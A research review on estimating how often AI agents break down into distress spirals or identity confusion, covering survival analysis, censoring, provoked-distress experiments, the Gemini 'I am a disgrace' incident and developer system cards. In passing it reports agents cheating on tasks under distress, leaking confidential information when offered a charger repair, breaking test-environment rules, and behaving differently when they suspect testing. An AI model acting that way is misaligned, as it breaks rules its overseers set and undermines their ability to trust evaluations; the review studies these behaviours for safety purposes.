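The evidence on timing mostly concerns agents that make errors or stop getting work done, not agents in distress. It can suggest what to look for, but it doesn't give the hazard rate of distress spirals.

Backlund and Petersson conclude that growing input can't fully explain why agents break down, though a popular idea is that agents go wrong once their memory is full. They compared the average day on which each of nine models in their vending-machine simulation stopped making sales with the average day on which its history reached the memory limit, and found a correlation of only 0.167. Seven of the nine stopped selling after their memory was full, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried on for another 51 days.

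That conclusion is reasonable, but the correlation adds little support. Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose figures probably come from a single run, stopped selling on day 25, and its memory filled on day 111. Without that model the correlation is 0.81. Even the higher figure wouldn't show that a full memory stops sales, because both measures count simulated days, and a model that does little each day will tend to reach both points later. The end of sales is also a poor stand-in for the start of a breakdown, because an agent that never fills its machine makes no sales in the first place. In the run with the appeal to the FBI, the agent was searching for emergency contacts by message 190 of 1,076.

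Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, also doubts that long input is the cause. Shortening the history made Mittal's agents fail sooner, whereas in Backlund and Petersson's simulation, agents with more memory did worse. The tasks may explain the difference, since Mittal's agents had to carry exact values, such as account balances, from one step to the next.

Mittal's study of nine models and 10,664 runs of artificial tasks claims that the hazard rises within a run, because the average accuracy per step falls from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. But the paper also reports that agents almost never recover from an error. If errors are permanent, the accuracy at a given step is the share of runs with no error so far, and that share falls whenever the hazard is above zero, even if the hazard isn't rising.

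If errors are permanent, the figures imply a falling hazard. In a 30-step run, an average accuracy of 0.58 over the first ten steps requires an error rate of about 10% per step. At a constant hazard, accuracy over the last ten steps would then average about 0.07, far below the 0.44 that Mittal reports, so most of the first errors must have come early. This may again be because the average mixes weak models that fail almost at once with strong ones that keep going.

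Mittal's results contain better evidence for a rising hazard. In one task, the agent follows a hidden chain of links, so the 16-link version begins much like the 8-link version. Qwen2.5-72B completed 87% of the 8-link runs. If the hazard were constant, it would have completed about 76% (0.87²) of the 16-link runs, but it completed 13%. The published percentages are consistent with only about 15 runs per length, and a limit on steps, if there was one, could also have caused the sudden drop.

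The paper's forecasts also need careful reading. From an average reliability of 0.61 per step, Mittal projects 42% success over 8 steps and 24% over 100. But compounding 0.61 per step gives about 2% over 8 steps and practically zero over 100. The projections could be averages over models and tasks, some of which hardly ever fail, but then a single reliability figure doesn't describe them all.

Errors may also make further errors more likely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a coding agent built on GPT-4 whose file edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. The failure may have confused the agent, or the file may have been hard to edit. If failed edits cause further errors, an agent's hazard would depend on what has happened in the run as well as how long the run has lasted.

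Khanal and colleagues give onset steps for their "meltdowns", which are bursts of varied tool use. For DeepSeek V3, the median onset was step 11 on the shortest tasks and step 17 on the longest. For MiniMax M2.5, the medians were steps 13 and 24. These medians cover only the runs that the detector flagged, and a run that ends at step 15 can't have an onset at step 24, so the later medians don't show that agents go longer without a meltdown on long tasks. The detector also compares two blocks of five tool calls, so if both have to be complete, it can't flag anything before step 10. Calculating a hazard would require the number of runs still going at each step.

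Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, counted the runs still going. They gave agents a version of the marshmallow test, a psychology experiment in which children can eat one treat now or get two by waiting. The agent could wait or eat at each of 20 steps. In 84,540 runs, about 6% of agents ate at the first step and about 17% ate at some point.

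The pooled hazard started high and then dropped, but the pattern varied by model. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite mostly gave in early, while Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had one peak early and another late. The hazard for GPT-4o mini was nearly flat, although only 15 of its runs ended in eating. Nearly a fifth of the agents that gave up in the last six steps blamed fatigue or boredom. Bogdanov and colleagues attribute this to human writing about self-control or to the nature of the task, and don't think the models were tired.

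The finding closest to an identity crisis comes from *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), in which customer agents negotiated with seller agents. Some customer agents began to speak as the seller, for instance as the hotel. This happened in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the kind of sale, typically from the seventh turn onwards. A customer agent that keeps talking as the hotel would meet the case definition for an identity crisis, because it claims a role it doesn't have.

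This fits a hazard that rises over the first few turns, but the study doesn't show what happens later because it capped conversations at about 12 turns per agent. The judge also read only the 93% of conversations that closed with a deal. If confused agents were less likely to reach a deal, the study missed some of the worst cases.

### Runs that end too soon

An agent that finishes a run without a breakdown might have had one an hour later. Its onset time is censored, meaning that the log shows only that any onset would have come after the end of the run. For example, Backlund and Petersson's results table lists the human player's sales as stopping on day 67, after 100% of the run, because the five-hour session ended then, not because the player had given up.

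Dropping censored runs would overstate the risk of breakdown, and treating them as complete would understate it. Suppose ten runs start, one breaks down in hour 2, four finish their work in hour 3, and one of the remaining five breaks down in hour 6. Two breakdowns in ten runs is 20%, but four of those runs never reached hour 6. The Kaplan–Meier method, which Bogdanov and colleagues used, calculates the share of ongoing runs that survive each time a breakdown occurs, then multiplies those shares together. This gives 9/10 × 4/5, or 72%, so the estimated risk by hour 6 is 28%.

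The method assumes that runs which stop early were no more likely to break down than those which continue. This is reasonable when every run has the same 20-step limit, but much less so when the stopping rule responds to the agent's behaviour, as several of Khanal and colleagues' rules did.

Their scaffold ended any run in which the agent made the same tool call with the same arguments three times in six steps. This saved money, but it also cut off the repetitive loops that Backlund and Petersson, among others, call meltdowns. The scaffold also ended a run if the agent kept replying in plain text after three reminders to use a tool. That rule would have ended the Gemini 2.0 Flash agent's run in the vending-machine simulation soon after the agent first gave up, before it recovered.

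A limit of 120,000 input tokens may have ended other runs early. If the limit counts the history that the model rereads at every step, an agent that adds 1,000 tokens per step reaches it at step 15 (1,000 × 15 × 16/2). Few runs might then have lasted much beyond the typical onset, whatever the official step limit, which the paper gives as 70 in one place and 50 in another.

Usage limits can bias the results. In a pilot study by Khanal and colleagues, three models on free accounts reached their daily limit after the short tasks but before the long ones. This inflated their success rates by up to 15%, and the researchers replaced those models in the main study.

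Operators cause a more serious problem when they stop agents that seem to be in trouble. Statisticians call this informative censoring, because whether a run is stopped is related to how likely it was to break down. Suppose four breakdowns would have occurred in 1,000 hours, but an operator stops three of those runs just before they break down. The log then shows one breakdown in almost 1,000 hours, so the estimated hazard is about a quarter of what it would have been without the operator. That estimate is correct for agents under this operator's supervision, but much too low for the same agents left alone overnight.

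A record of why each run stopped narrows the range of possible breakdown counts. If the log contains 4 breakdowns and 6 runs that someone stopped because of trouble, there would have been between 4 and 10 breakdowns without intervention. If the log doesn't give reasons, the upper figure could be far higher.

Successful runs can distort the hazard in the opposite direction. Agents that are doing well finish, so the runs still going after eight hours are mostly stuck. The hazard may then appear to rise even if no agent becomes more likely to break down over time.

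### Recovery, duration and repeats

If breakdowns are rare, the share of an agent's time they take up is roughly the hourly rate multiplied by the average duration. At 4 breakdowns per 1,000 hours, that share is 0.2% if each lasts half an hour and 4% if each lasts ten hours.

Durations can be censored too. Gemini 2.0 Flash's episode lasted about 840 messages before the agent recovered. The agent in the FBI run sent its first emergency email at message 193 and had still not recovered when the run ended at message 1,076, so its breakdown lasted at least 880 messages. An average that treats 880 as the full length will be too low.

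*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* argues that survival over long runs depends mainly on how often agents recover from errors. In its illustrative model, an agent has a 3% chance of making an error at each step, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of ruining the run. Without recovery, about 11% of runs would survive 100 steps. If the agent had a 10% chance per step of noticing and fixing the error, 44% would survive, and with a 50% chance, 77% would. If breakdowns also result from uncorrected mistakes, as they did in the vending-machine simulation, better error-checking could prevent many breakdowns even if agents made just as many mistakes.

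An agent that recovers from a breakdown can break down again, and the rate of second breakdowns needs a separate estimate. Suppose runs with no earlier breakdown total 1,000 hours and contain 4 breakdowns, while runs that have recovered from one total 20 hours and contain 2. The rate is then 4 per 1,000 hours for the first group and 100 per 1,000 hours for the second. Despairing text left in the history may have triggered the repeats, or those runs may have been difficult from the start. A combined rate of about 6 per 1,000 hours would hide the higher rate, which is the most useful number in the log for an operator deciding whether to restart a recovered agent.

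### Hours, steps or tokens

The best unit of exposure depends on the comparison, especially when models work at different speeds. In an invented example, two agents each break down once every 50,000 steps, but agent B takes steps four times as fast as agent A and writes four times as much text per step.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per hour | 200 | 800 |
| Tokens written per step | 250 | 1,000 |
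| Breakdowns per 100,000 steps | 2 | 2 |
| Breakdowns per 1,000 hours | 4 | 16 |
| Breakdowns per 100 million tokens written | 8 | 2 |

The two agents break down equally often per step, but B breaks down four times as often per hour, and A four times as often per token. An operator planning night shifts needs the hourly rate, because it determines how often someone will have to step in. The per-step rate is usually fairer for comparing models, because it doesn't depend on hardware speed.

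B may also finish a job in a quarter of the time. If both agents need 10,000 steps, A takes 50 hours and B takes 12.5, and each has an 18% chance of a breakdown during the job. Someone who pays for finished work would have no reason to prefer A, even though it breaks down much less often per hour.

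## Breakdown rates under deliberate provocation

Breakdowns that happen a few times in 1,000 agent-hours take a long time to collect, so some researchers provoke them. They put a model under pressure that seems likely to cause a breakdown and count how often one occurs. This yields far more cases for the same effort, but the resulting rate is conditional on that pressure. To estimate how often it will cause breakdowns in ordinary work, an operator also needs to know how often the same pressure occurs there.

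### Rejecting every answer

The most detailed rates of provoked distress come from *Gemma Needs Help*. Soligo and colleagues asked nine models questions and repeatedly told them their answers were wrong. They collected 4,000 responses from each model, half of them in three-turn conversations (a turn is a user message and a reply) about number puzzles with no solution. In one puzzle, the model had to make 156 from the numbers 4, 6, 25 and 100 without producing 150 at any step, and the prompt included a false claim that someone had verified a solution. Other conversations began with an easy question, such as the capital of France, or with a prompt from WildChat, a collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. Most rejections were neutral ("No, that's not right. Try again."), but some were aggressive, sarcastic or disappointed. The conversations lasted three, five or eight turns.

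The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, picked out the most negative sentence in each reply and scored it from 0 to 10. Soligo and colleagues treat a score of 5 or more as high. A second model rescored 260 replies. Its scores correlated at 0.79 with the first judge's and were within one point of them 78% of the time. The agreement is decent, but two language models can make the same mistake, and the check didn't compare either of them with people.

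In the eight-turn puzzle conversations, over 70% of samples from Gemma 3 27B, a publicly downloadable Google model, contained a high score. The share was under 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. In its worst responses, Gemma wrote broken sentences followed by rows of crying emojis. Gemini 2.5 Flash also produced long passages of self-condemnation, but they stayed coherent.

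The eight-turn test had 200 samples per model, so "under 1%" means at most one sample. One in 200 is 0.5%, with a 95% interval whose upper end is about 2.8%. The gap between Gemma and the other models is far too large to be chance, but 200 samples are too few to rank the other models.

Non-Google models are affected too. In an earlier, rougher version of the test, Microsoft's small Phi-4 multimodal model scored 5 or more in 20% of its fifth-turn replies. Gemma scored that high in 34% of its fifth-turn replies in this version and about 80% in the main puzzle test. The earlier version included some solvable puzzles, used the single word "Incorrect" as the reply to every attempt, and had a different judge. The same model's conditional rate can therefore more than double when researchers change details of the pressure and the scoring.

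### Which part of the pressure matters

Soligo and colleagues also changed one part of the puzzle conversations at a time to see what was upsetting Gemma:

| What Gemma saw | Average score | Share scoring 5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections and its own earlier replies | Rose to 5.5 by turn 8 | About 80% at turn 5 |
| The same history, pasted into one message | Rose to 5.7 by turn 8 | 77% at turn 8 |
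| Rejections, with its own replies hidden | Rose from 1.7 to 3.4 | About 14% at turn 5 |
| "Continue" or "Okay" instead of rejections | Stayed at about 1.7 | Close to zero |

The last row suggests that working on an impossible task for many turns isn't enough to cause distress. Soligo and colleagues conclude that negative feedback is the main driver. But a model may treat "Okay" as a sign that the puzzle is solved, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a person's criticism from the effect of evidence that an attempt failed. For agents, that evidence usually comes from a tool, for example when a test fails or a page doesn't load. If an error message has the same effect as a user's rejection, agents encounter this trigger all the time.

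Hiding the model's own replies reduced high scores from about 80% to 14%, which supports the idea that an outburst left in the history makes another more likely. However, hiding the replies removed the failed attempts along with the despairing language, and either could have caused the escalation. If the language is the cause, an operator can have the scaffold summarize old history by listing what the agent has tried and leaving out how it described itself.

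Adding reassuring sentences to the prompt and to each follow-up also helped, lowering Gemma's average score in three-turn conversations from 4.3 to 2. About one reply in ten still scored 5 or more, so an encouraging system prompt would be easy to add but only a weak precaution.

### Collapse or reasonable protest

*Model Drama*, a blog post written with help from Claude, objects that the scoring can't distinguish a model that is breaking down from one that is sensibly pushing back. It cites three of the highest-scoring replies to WildChat prompts, all of which it regards as signs of competence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 4 for refusing to invent facts about a "De Monsa rule" it didn't recognize. GPT-5.2 scored 5 for explaining that the numbers in a calculus problem made no sense. Grok 4.1 scored 6 for accusing the user of trying to manipulate it.

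The judge's instructions partly support this. The judge is supposed to ignore repeated attempts and count only explicitly frustrated, angry or distressed language, with a quotation as evidence. But the instructions make no exception for justified anger, so Grok's sharp reply qualifies. Some scores are wrong even under these instructions. GPT-5.2's excerpt expresses no emotion and only describes a radius that would have to "expand violently". OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 5 for the phrase "unbearable text mode" in a list of font settings.

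These errors don't explain the gap between Gemma and the calmer models. Each of the three replies in the post was the highest-scoring of hundreds from its model, and Claude's was still below the threshold. Wrongly counting protests and font settings makes the calm models look worse than they are, so removing those cases would widen the gap. Gemma's worst replies don't read as protest either; in one, it begs the user to stop because "It is HURTING".

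The low bar for a score of 5 is a bigger problem for estimating a breakdown rate. One of Gemma's replies scored 6 for apologising for its "absolutely abysmal performance" and saying that it was failing spectacularly. One such self-condemning passage isn't a distress spiral under the draft case definition, which requires three passages and language that gets stronger over time. The paper's training data included 33 Gemma replies that scored 5 or more, and 25 of them scored only 5 or 6. They aren't a random sample, but they suggest that a stricter threshold could lower the 70% considerably. However, the rising average shows escalation across the test as a whole, so many of those conversations would probably meet the definition.

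Scoring a reply by its worst sentence also makes long replies look worse than short ones, because they contain more sentences. Soligo and colleagues trained Gemma on 650 calm replies, mixed with ordinary training examples. In one version of this training, the model's replies to puzzles with emotional rejections grew from an average of 447 words to 1,074, and its scores rose slightly. The researchers suspect that the extra text gave it more opportunities to express emotion.

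### Where the distress comes from and how training changed it

Developers first train a language model to continue text, using a huge collection of writing, which produces a base model. They then train it further to behave as an assistant, a stage called post-training. Soligo and colleagues compared the base and assistant versions of Gemma, Qwen (from Alibaba) and OLMo to find out which stage makes Gemma fragile.

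Base models don't hold conversations reliably, so the researchers gave all six versions the same unfinished replies to continue. They took 20 of Gemma's frustrated replies, cut each one off at the first emotional word, and had another model reword them to make the style less recognisably Gemma's. They also cut the ten replies about puzzles at an earlier point, where the text was still neutral. The three base models behaved similarly. Given the neutral openings, the assistant version of Gemma produced high scores in 6% of continuations, compared with 2% for its base version and none for the assistant versions of Qwen and OLMo.

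This suggests that post-training made Gemma more prone to distress while it made the other two calmer. The percentages are rough because they come from only ten openings, all taken from conversations in which Gemma had already become upset. The researchers had no access to Google's training data, so they can't say what in it caused the difference.

The researchers found a fix using direct preference optimisation. They collected 280 pairs of Gemma replies to puzzles, each with one calm and one frustrated reply, and trained the model to make the calm reply more likely than the frustrated one. The share of high scores, averaged over the tests, fell from 35% to 0.3%. It also fell for ordinary questions, which the training data didn't include, and the model did no worse on tests of mathematics, science and reasoning.

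The fix prevents distress much better than it ends it. When the researchers cut off extremely distressed replies shortly before the end and let the trained model continue, 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or more. The trained model did better than the original Gemma and about as well as the base model, but no model they tried recovered consistently. An operator who installed such a fix might see far fewer breakdowns, but the remaining ones could last as long as before. The experiment covers only the next stretch of text, so it doesn't show how long those breakdowns would last.

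Training of this kind could also stop a model from writing about distress without changing whatever produced the writing, and anyone counting breakdowns from transcripts would miss the problem. Soligo and colleagues looked for this by checking which emotional words the model's middle layers favoured as it processed a distressed conversation. After the training, the layers favoured negative words much less, even when the original and retrained models processed identical text. Changing only the last 20 layers, those closest to the output, didn't work. Both results suggest that the training changed more than the wording, though the researchers caution that hidden emotions would be hard to detect reliably.

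### An agent that could not recharge

All of these figures come from chats in which the model had no tools and the user rejected every answer for at most eight turns. The model could not look anything up, run a test, ask someone else or delete a file. An agent has more ways to solve a problem and can do more damage. Its runs may also last hundreds of steps, and the tests can't show whether Gemma's score would keep rising, level off or fall over a run that long.

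The closest case of similar pressure on an agent with tools involved a robot. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models could run a small wheeled robot in an office, with tasks such as delivering butter. During early development at Andon Labs, the battery ran low and the charging dock stopped working. The agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept receiving the same instruction to return to the dock. At first it responded sensibly, reporting that docking had timed out and recommending that someone check the dock. By what it labelled loop 21, it was announcing a total system failure. It later diagnosed itself with "docking anxiety", and by loop 25 it was writing a musical about being stuck.

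Much of this reads as parody, but the agent had replaced useful work with pages of panic and self-doubt, so it meets the draft definition of a distress spiral. The instruction was neutral, with no criticism of the agent, and the problem came from the dock. A failing tool and a repeated order may therefore be enough to set off a spiral, at least in this model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also reported its vending-machine fee to the FBI, and the robot used an extension of the scaffold from that test. Two of the best-known breakdowns thus come from one model in closely related software, which makes them weaker evidence about agents in general than two unrelated cases would be.

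Sharrock and colleagues tried to reproduce the breakdown in newer models and could not. Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt to charge, but produced nothing like Claude 3.5 Sonnet's monologues. They don't report how many attempts they made or name the other models, and a few runs without a breakdown would rule out only a high breakdown rate. They also give no rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare with, since they describe only the one accidental episode.

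The team later recreated the same situation deliberately. They made agents believe that the battery was low and the charger broken, then offered to fix the charger in exchange for confidential information. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of an open laptop, possibly without realising that the screen was confidential, while GPT-5 withheld the picture but revealed where the laptop was. These trials test whether a desperate agent will break rules. The paper reports no distress score from them, although the researchers could have measured one under these conditions.

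### Provoking a loss of identity

Researchers have studied identity less than distress, and the existing studies measure something slightly different from an identity crisis. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of three open models for signs that they were slipping out of their usual character. They had each model play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a pirate, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They then subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the model answering as itself. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space, and a model's position along it shows how closely it resembles its normal assistant character.

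Another language model, playing the user, then held 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to their normal position when helping with code and writing, but moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or dealt with the nature of AI. They moved most when the user asked about the model's inner workings or experiences, revealed emotional vulnerability, or requested writing in a particular voice. Clearly defined tasks and technical questions kept them in character.

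This drift seems to depend less on conversation history than Gemma's distress does. The latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. In one example, Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play a broker in inside information. It drifted back towards its normal character after a series of ordinary requests for explanations, then refused about half the time when they asked for help with a fake passport. A scaffold might therefore steady a drifting agent by giving it a plain, well-defined task, whereas a despairing agent may need its history cleaned up. These studies did not test either remedy on agents.

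The position along the axis is an average with no threshold beyond which a model counts as confused, and many of the characters at the far end are harmless, so it can't be read as a breakdown rate. The link to false claims of humanity comes from a separate experiment. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen to act as a debugger and asked its name, it answered that it was Qwen. When they artificially pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. This makes it plausible that drift causes some identity crises, but people running agents don't manipulate their activations. The three models were also fairly small, used no tools and did no extended reasoning.

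Only one kind of identity confusion has a measured rate in agents with tools. Shekkizhar and colleagues found an agent speaking as the other side in 5% to 70% of negotiations. The only pressure came from talking with another agent whose goals differed, without any attack or insult. Their judge counted a case after one out-of-role message. The draft definition of an identity crisis requires the agent to repeat the claim or act on it, so the rate of identity crises in those conversations may be lower.

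How often models lost their role depended heavily on the situation. GPT-4o did so in 58% of car sales, 25% of hotel bookings and 17% of supply negotiations. Gemini 2.5 Flash had high rates throughout, at 64% to 73%, while GPT-5 ranged from 2% to 10%. Larger models weren't reliably better, since Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B had a lower rate than many of them, at 11.5%. In conversations between a doctor and a patient, where neither side was selling anything, most models never lost their role, but Llama 3.1 8B did in 30%. A single figure for "identity failures in agents" would depend almost entirely on which models and conversations were included.

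Reasoning made little difference. Models that reasoned before answering lost their role in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for those that did not, and more reasoning effort didn't help further. Explicit instructions to represent only the customer helped some models but barely affected Gemini 2.5 Flash. Requiring the agent to state its role in every message worked better, lowering the rate to about 9%. However, Shekkizhar and colleagues tested this only on GPT and Claude models, because of technical problems using the format with Gemini models. The 9% therefore excludes the most susceptible models and can't be compared directly with the 70%.

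No published study seems to give a rate for how often an agent with tools claims a body or a human past, as in the blue-blazer incident. The studies of drift and role loss suggest situations to test, such as long exchanges between agents and conversations with customers who keep asking what the agent is.

### From a conditional rate to a field rate

An operator can turn these conditional rates into a field rate, the rate in ordinary use, with the same multiplication as for Jha and colleagues' "meltdowns". If users reject an agent's work repeatedly in 2% of runs, and the agent breaks down in 70% of those, this trigger adds 1.4 percentage points to the overall breakdown rate. An agent with a conditional rate of 0.5% would add only 0.01 points. With several triggers, the contributions add up:

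field rate = *f*₁*c*₁ + *f*₂*c*₂ + … + *f*₀*c*₀

Here *f* is the share of runs in each group, *c* is the share of those runs that break down, and the last term covers runs with no known trigger. The groups must not overlap. Runs with both a hostile user and a broken tool need their own group, because including them under both triggers would count their breakdowns twice.

The trigger in the formula also has to match the one in the experiment. Gemma's 70% applies to eight-turn conversations in which the user rejected every answer, and most real users probably give up sooner. In the following invented example, one run in ten includes at least one rejection, but very few include eight:

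| Rejections in the run | Share of runs | Share that break down | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1 or 2 | 8% | 1% | 0.08% |
| 3 to 7 | 1.8% | 30% | 0.54% |
| 8 or more | 0.2% | 70% | 0.14% |
| All runs | 100% | | 0.77% |

Applying the 70% rate to every run with a rejection would give a predicted breakdown rate of 7%, about nine times too high. Most breakdowns occur in runs with three to seven rejections, which are less extreme than the eight-turn test but much more common.

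*Model Drama* argues that the problem is unrealistic because sensible people don't pay to goad a model, which implies that *f* in the formula is close to zero. That may be true of deliberate abuse, but a coding agent with a faulty test can receive repeated rejections without anyone trying to provoke it. If those rejections affect the agent as a user's do, *f* could be substantial for some operators and negligible for others.

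The frequency of the trigger is often less certain than the breakdown rate once it occurs. If an operator estimates that repeated rejection happens in 0.2% to 5% of runs, and 70% of those runs end in breakdown, then repeated rejection would account for breakdowns in 0.14% to 3.5% of all runs. Counting rejections in the operator's own logs would narrow that range far more than running ten thousand more provoked conversations.

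A large gap between two models in a provocation test can also be smaller in ordinary use. Suppose one model breaks down in 70% of triggered runs and another in 0.5%, a ratio of 140 to 1. If the trigger occurs in 2% of runs, and both models also break down in 0.1% of the remaining runs for unrelated reasons, their overall rates are about 1.5% and 0.11%. The ratio is then about 14 to 1, and about 90% of the second model's breakdowns have causes that the test didn't include.

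## Rates measured in real use

A provocation test can find only the breakdowns its designers thought to provoke. Logs of ordinary use also contain the others, and they show how often each trigger occurs, so a breakdown rate counted from them doesn't need to be converted into a rate for real use. Few such rates are public. Google has given an upper limit for a bug, Anthropic's published summaries describe its models' mood in words, not numbers, and one public experiment has thousands of hours of logs in which anyone could count breakdowns.

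### Gemini in the summer of 2025

Between June and early August 2025, users reported sessions in which Gemini wrote self-condemning messages. The AI Incident Database groups these sessions under one number, *Incident 1173*, so a tally of incidents counts them all as one.

The best-documented case ended with Gemini repeating "I am a disgrace" 86 times. The user had left it to debug a compiler in Cursor, a code editor, and returned to find the log. According to PC Gamer, Gemini began by calling itself cautiously optimistic. Two attempts later it called itself "an absolute fool", and after four more it said it was "defeated". It then made over 20 further attempts, calling itself "a monument to hubris" and "a broken man". Other Reddit users reported similar behaviour, but nobody knows how many users had seen nothing like it.

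On 7 August, Logan Kilpatrick attributed the behaviour to an "infinite looping bug". That fits the 86 repetitions and may explain why Gemini kept retrying. It explains the earlier messages less convincingly, because they got gloomier without repeating themselves. Soligo and colleagues later provoked similar language by rejecting models' answers. They also tried many other models informally and found none as depressive as Google's. Gemini may therefore have already tended towards such language, with the bug making it much more visible.

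Google told Ars Technica that the bug affected less than 1% of Gemini traffic, but what that figure means depends on the bug's cause. If Google counted loops, the figure includes loops of harmless text and leaves out despair that never looped. It is also only an upper limit, so the actual rate could be 0.9% or 0.0001%. As quoted, it doesn't include the number of affected sessions, the period covered or the method of detection.

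Even an exact share of traffic would say little about long agent runs, because short chats can make up most of the traffic. In an invented example, a service handles 10 million requests in a day. Of these, 9.5 million come from 1.9 million chats of five requests each, and the other 500,000 come from 5,000 agent runs of 100 requests each. Suppose 30,000 requests, or 0.3% of traffic, produce despairing text. They could be distributed in very different ways:

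| Where the 30,000 requests occur | Chats affected | Agent runs affected |
|---|---|---|
| One in each of 30,000 chats | 1.6% | 0% |
| Thirty in each of 1,000 agent runs | 0% | 20% |
| Six in each of 5,000 agent runs | 0% | 100% |

In the last row, every agent run goes wrong, yet Google could still truthfully say the problem affects less than 1% of traffic. The second row is plausible for a run that spirals, since the compiler case had over 20 attempts after Gemini first declared itself defeated. To rule out the last two rows, Google would have to publish the share separately for long agent runs. PC Gamer noted that Kilpatrick had not followed up on his statement. Even a fix that stopped the repetition might not have stopped the despairing messages.

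### Distress in Anthropic's system cards

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, which Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes as technical reports on how an AI system was developed, evaluated and deployed. Anthropic's cards cover model welfare, the company's term for the possible interests of the model, and a reader would look there for a rate of distress.

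In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic assessed model welfare as part of a broad review of the model's behaviour, alongside sabotage and other risks. The later card for Claude Mythos Preview has a long section on welfare. It covers apparent affect, the emotion that a model's behaviour seems to express, separately for training, deployment and conversations with simulated users. Another part covers distress when a task fails.

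A distress rate measured in one of these settings would not apply to the others. In training, a model attempts huge numbers of tasks, some too hard for it, usually with no person present, whereas deployment includes much easy work.

For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic summarises affect in training, deployment and behavioural tests as "neutral to mildly positive". That describes the typical case, not how often breakdowns happen. Suppose a judge scores affect from −5 to +5 and the average is +0.5. If one run in 1,000 then turns into a breakdown that scores −5, the average falls by only about 0.006, and "mildly positive" is still accurate. At that rate, a company with a million such runs a day would have about 1,000 breakdowns daily.

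The same summary does give a rate for a different behaviour. Opus 5 took certain unwanted steps to complete a user's task in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is normally one reply from the model, so the share of long runs affected could be much higher. At 0.01% per reply, 18% of 2,000-reply runs would be affected if the cases were independent, and fewer if they cluster in a few difficult runs. Anthropic can evidently monitor real or internal use for a rare behaviour and publish the result. A similar rate for distress spirals would be more useful to operators than a description of the average mood.

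Anthropic also interviews its models about themselves. In these automated interviews, Opus 5's ratings of its own sentiment were among the highest and most consistent of any model the company had evaluated. However, interviews are a poor substitute for logs because they don't include repeated failures. A model that describes its circumstances calmly at the start of a conversation may write very differently after its fortieth failed test.

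Some detection methods measure the model's internal activity. According to *Section 5*, an online digest of the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic used probes that estimate emotions from this activity, including during deployment. It also examined the activity in episodes where distress seemed to lead the model to cheat on a task. Probes could detect something resembling panic building up in an agent whose messages stay polite, which a judge reading the transcript would miss. But a probe gives a continuous reading at every step, so someone still has to choose the level that counts as a breakdown.

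The digest also reports that Mythos Preview was "probably the most psychologically settled model" Anthropic had trained, and that it did better than Opus 4.6 on almost all welfare measures in automated tests. These results rank the models but don't show how often they break down. A model could rank first by cutting its breakdown rate from 10% to 5% or from 0.01% to 0.005%, and an operator could stop worrying about breakdowns only in the second case.

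In November 2026, Anthropic released its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found few surprises in the system card's welfare assessment and moved it to the end of his review because he concentrates on what is new. That is sensible for a reviewer, but it means that a steady rate of distress, which an operator would like to know, gets less attention than a change. Task failure has its own heading in his discussion of welfare, as it did in the Mythos Preview card, so it seems to be the trigger that Anthropic and its readers watch most closely.

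Figures from real use are also needed because models may behave differently when they suspect a test. Both versions of the 5.2 model were more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A model's distress score in simulated conversations will be too low if it writes more calmly when it suspects a test, or too high if it becomes more dramatic because it thinks the tester wants drama. Correcting for either error requires a count from ordinary work for comparison.

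Better numbers are available for other failures. Help Net Security reports how often each of five Claude models broke the rules of its test environment in more than 1,800 scenarios, from 3.1% of scenarios for Mythos 5.2 to 39% for Mythos 5. Readers can calculate that the newest model, Mythos 5.2, broke the rules in at least 56 scenarios, and they know what kind of test produced the figure. These rates are conditional too, because most of the scenarios could only be solved by breaking the rules, but they show that a report can include a numerator and a denominator in very little space.

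OpenAI's closest figure, discussed in *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), concerns how ChatGPT responds to users in emotional distress, rather than distress in models. The company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reports that responses falling short of its standards fell by 65% to 80%. Even a similar figure for models in distress would leave the rate unknown, because a percentage reduction doesn't give the starting point. If 10% of responses had been inadequate, 2% to 3.5% would still be; if 0.1% had been, 0.02% to 0.035% would still be.

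### Countable hours in the AI Village

The AI Village is the most promising public source for estimating how often agents break down. Its organiser, AI Digest, gives agents from several companies a computer each and a shared chat, and sets them open-ended goals. Anyone can watch the agents or read the chat logs afterwards. This record includes the uneventful hours that shared screenshots leave out, as well as the strange ones.

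AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that 11 agents were running at once for four hours a day, which comes to 44 agent-hours of exposure a day. By then the project had hosted 19 models: eight from OpenAI, seven from Anthropic, two from Google, and one each from xAI and DeepSeek.

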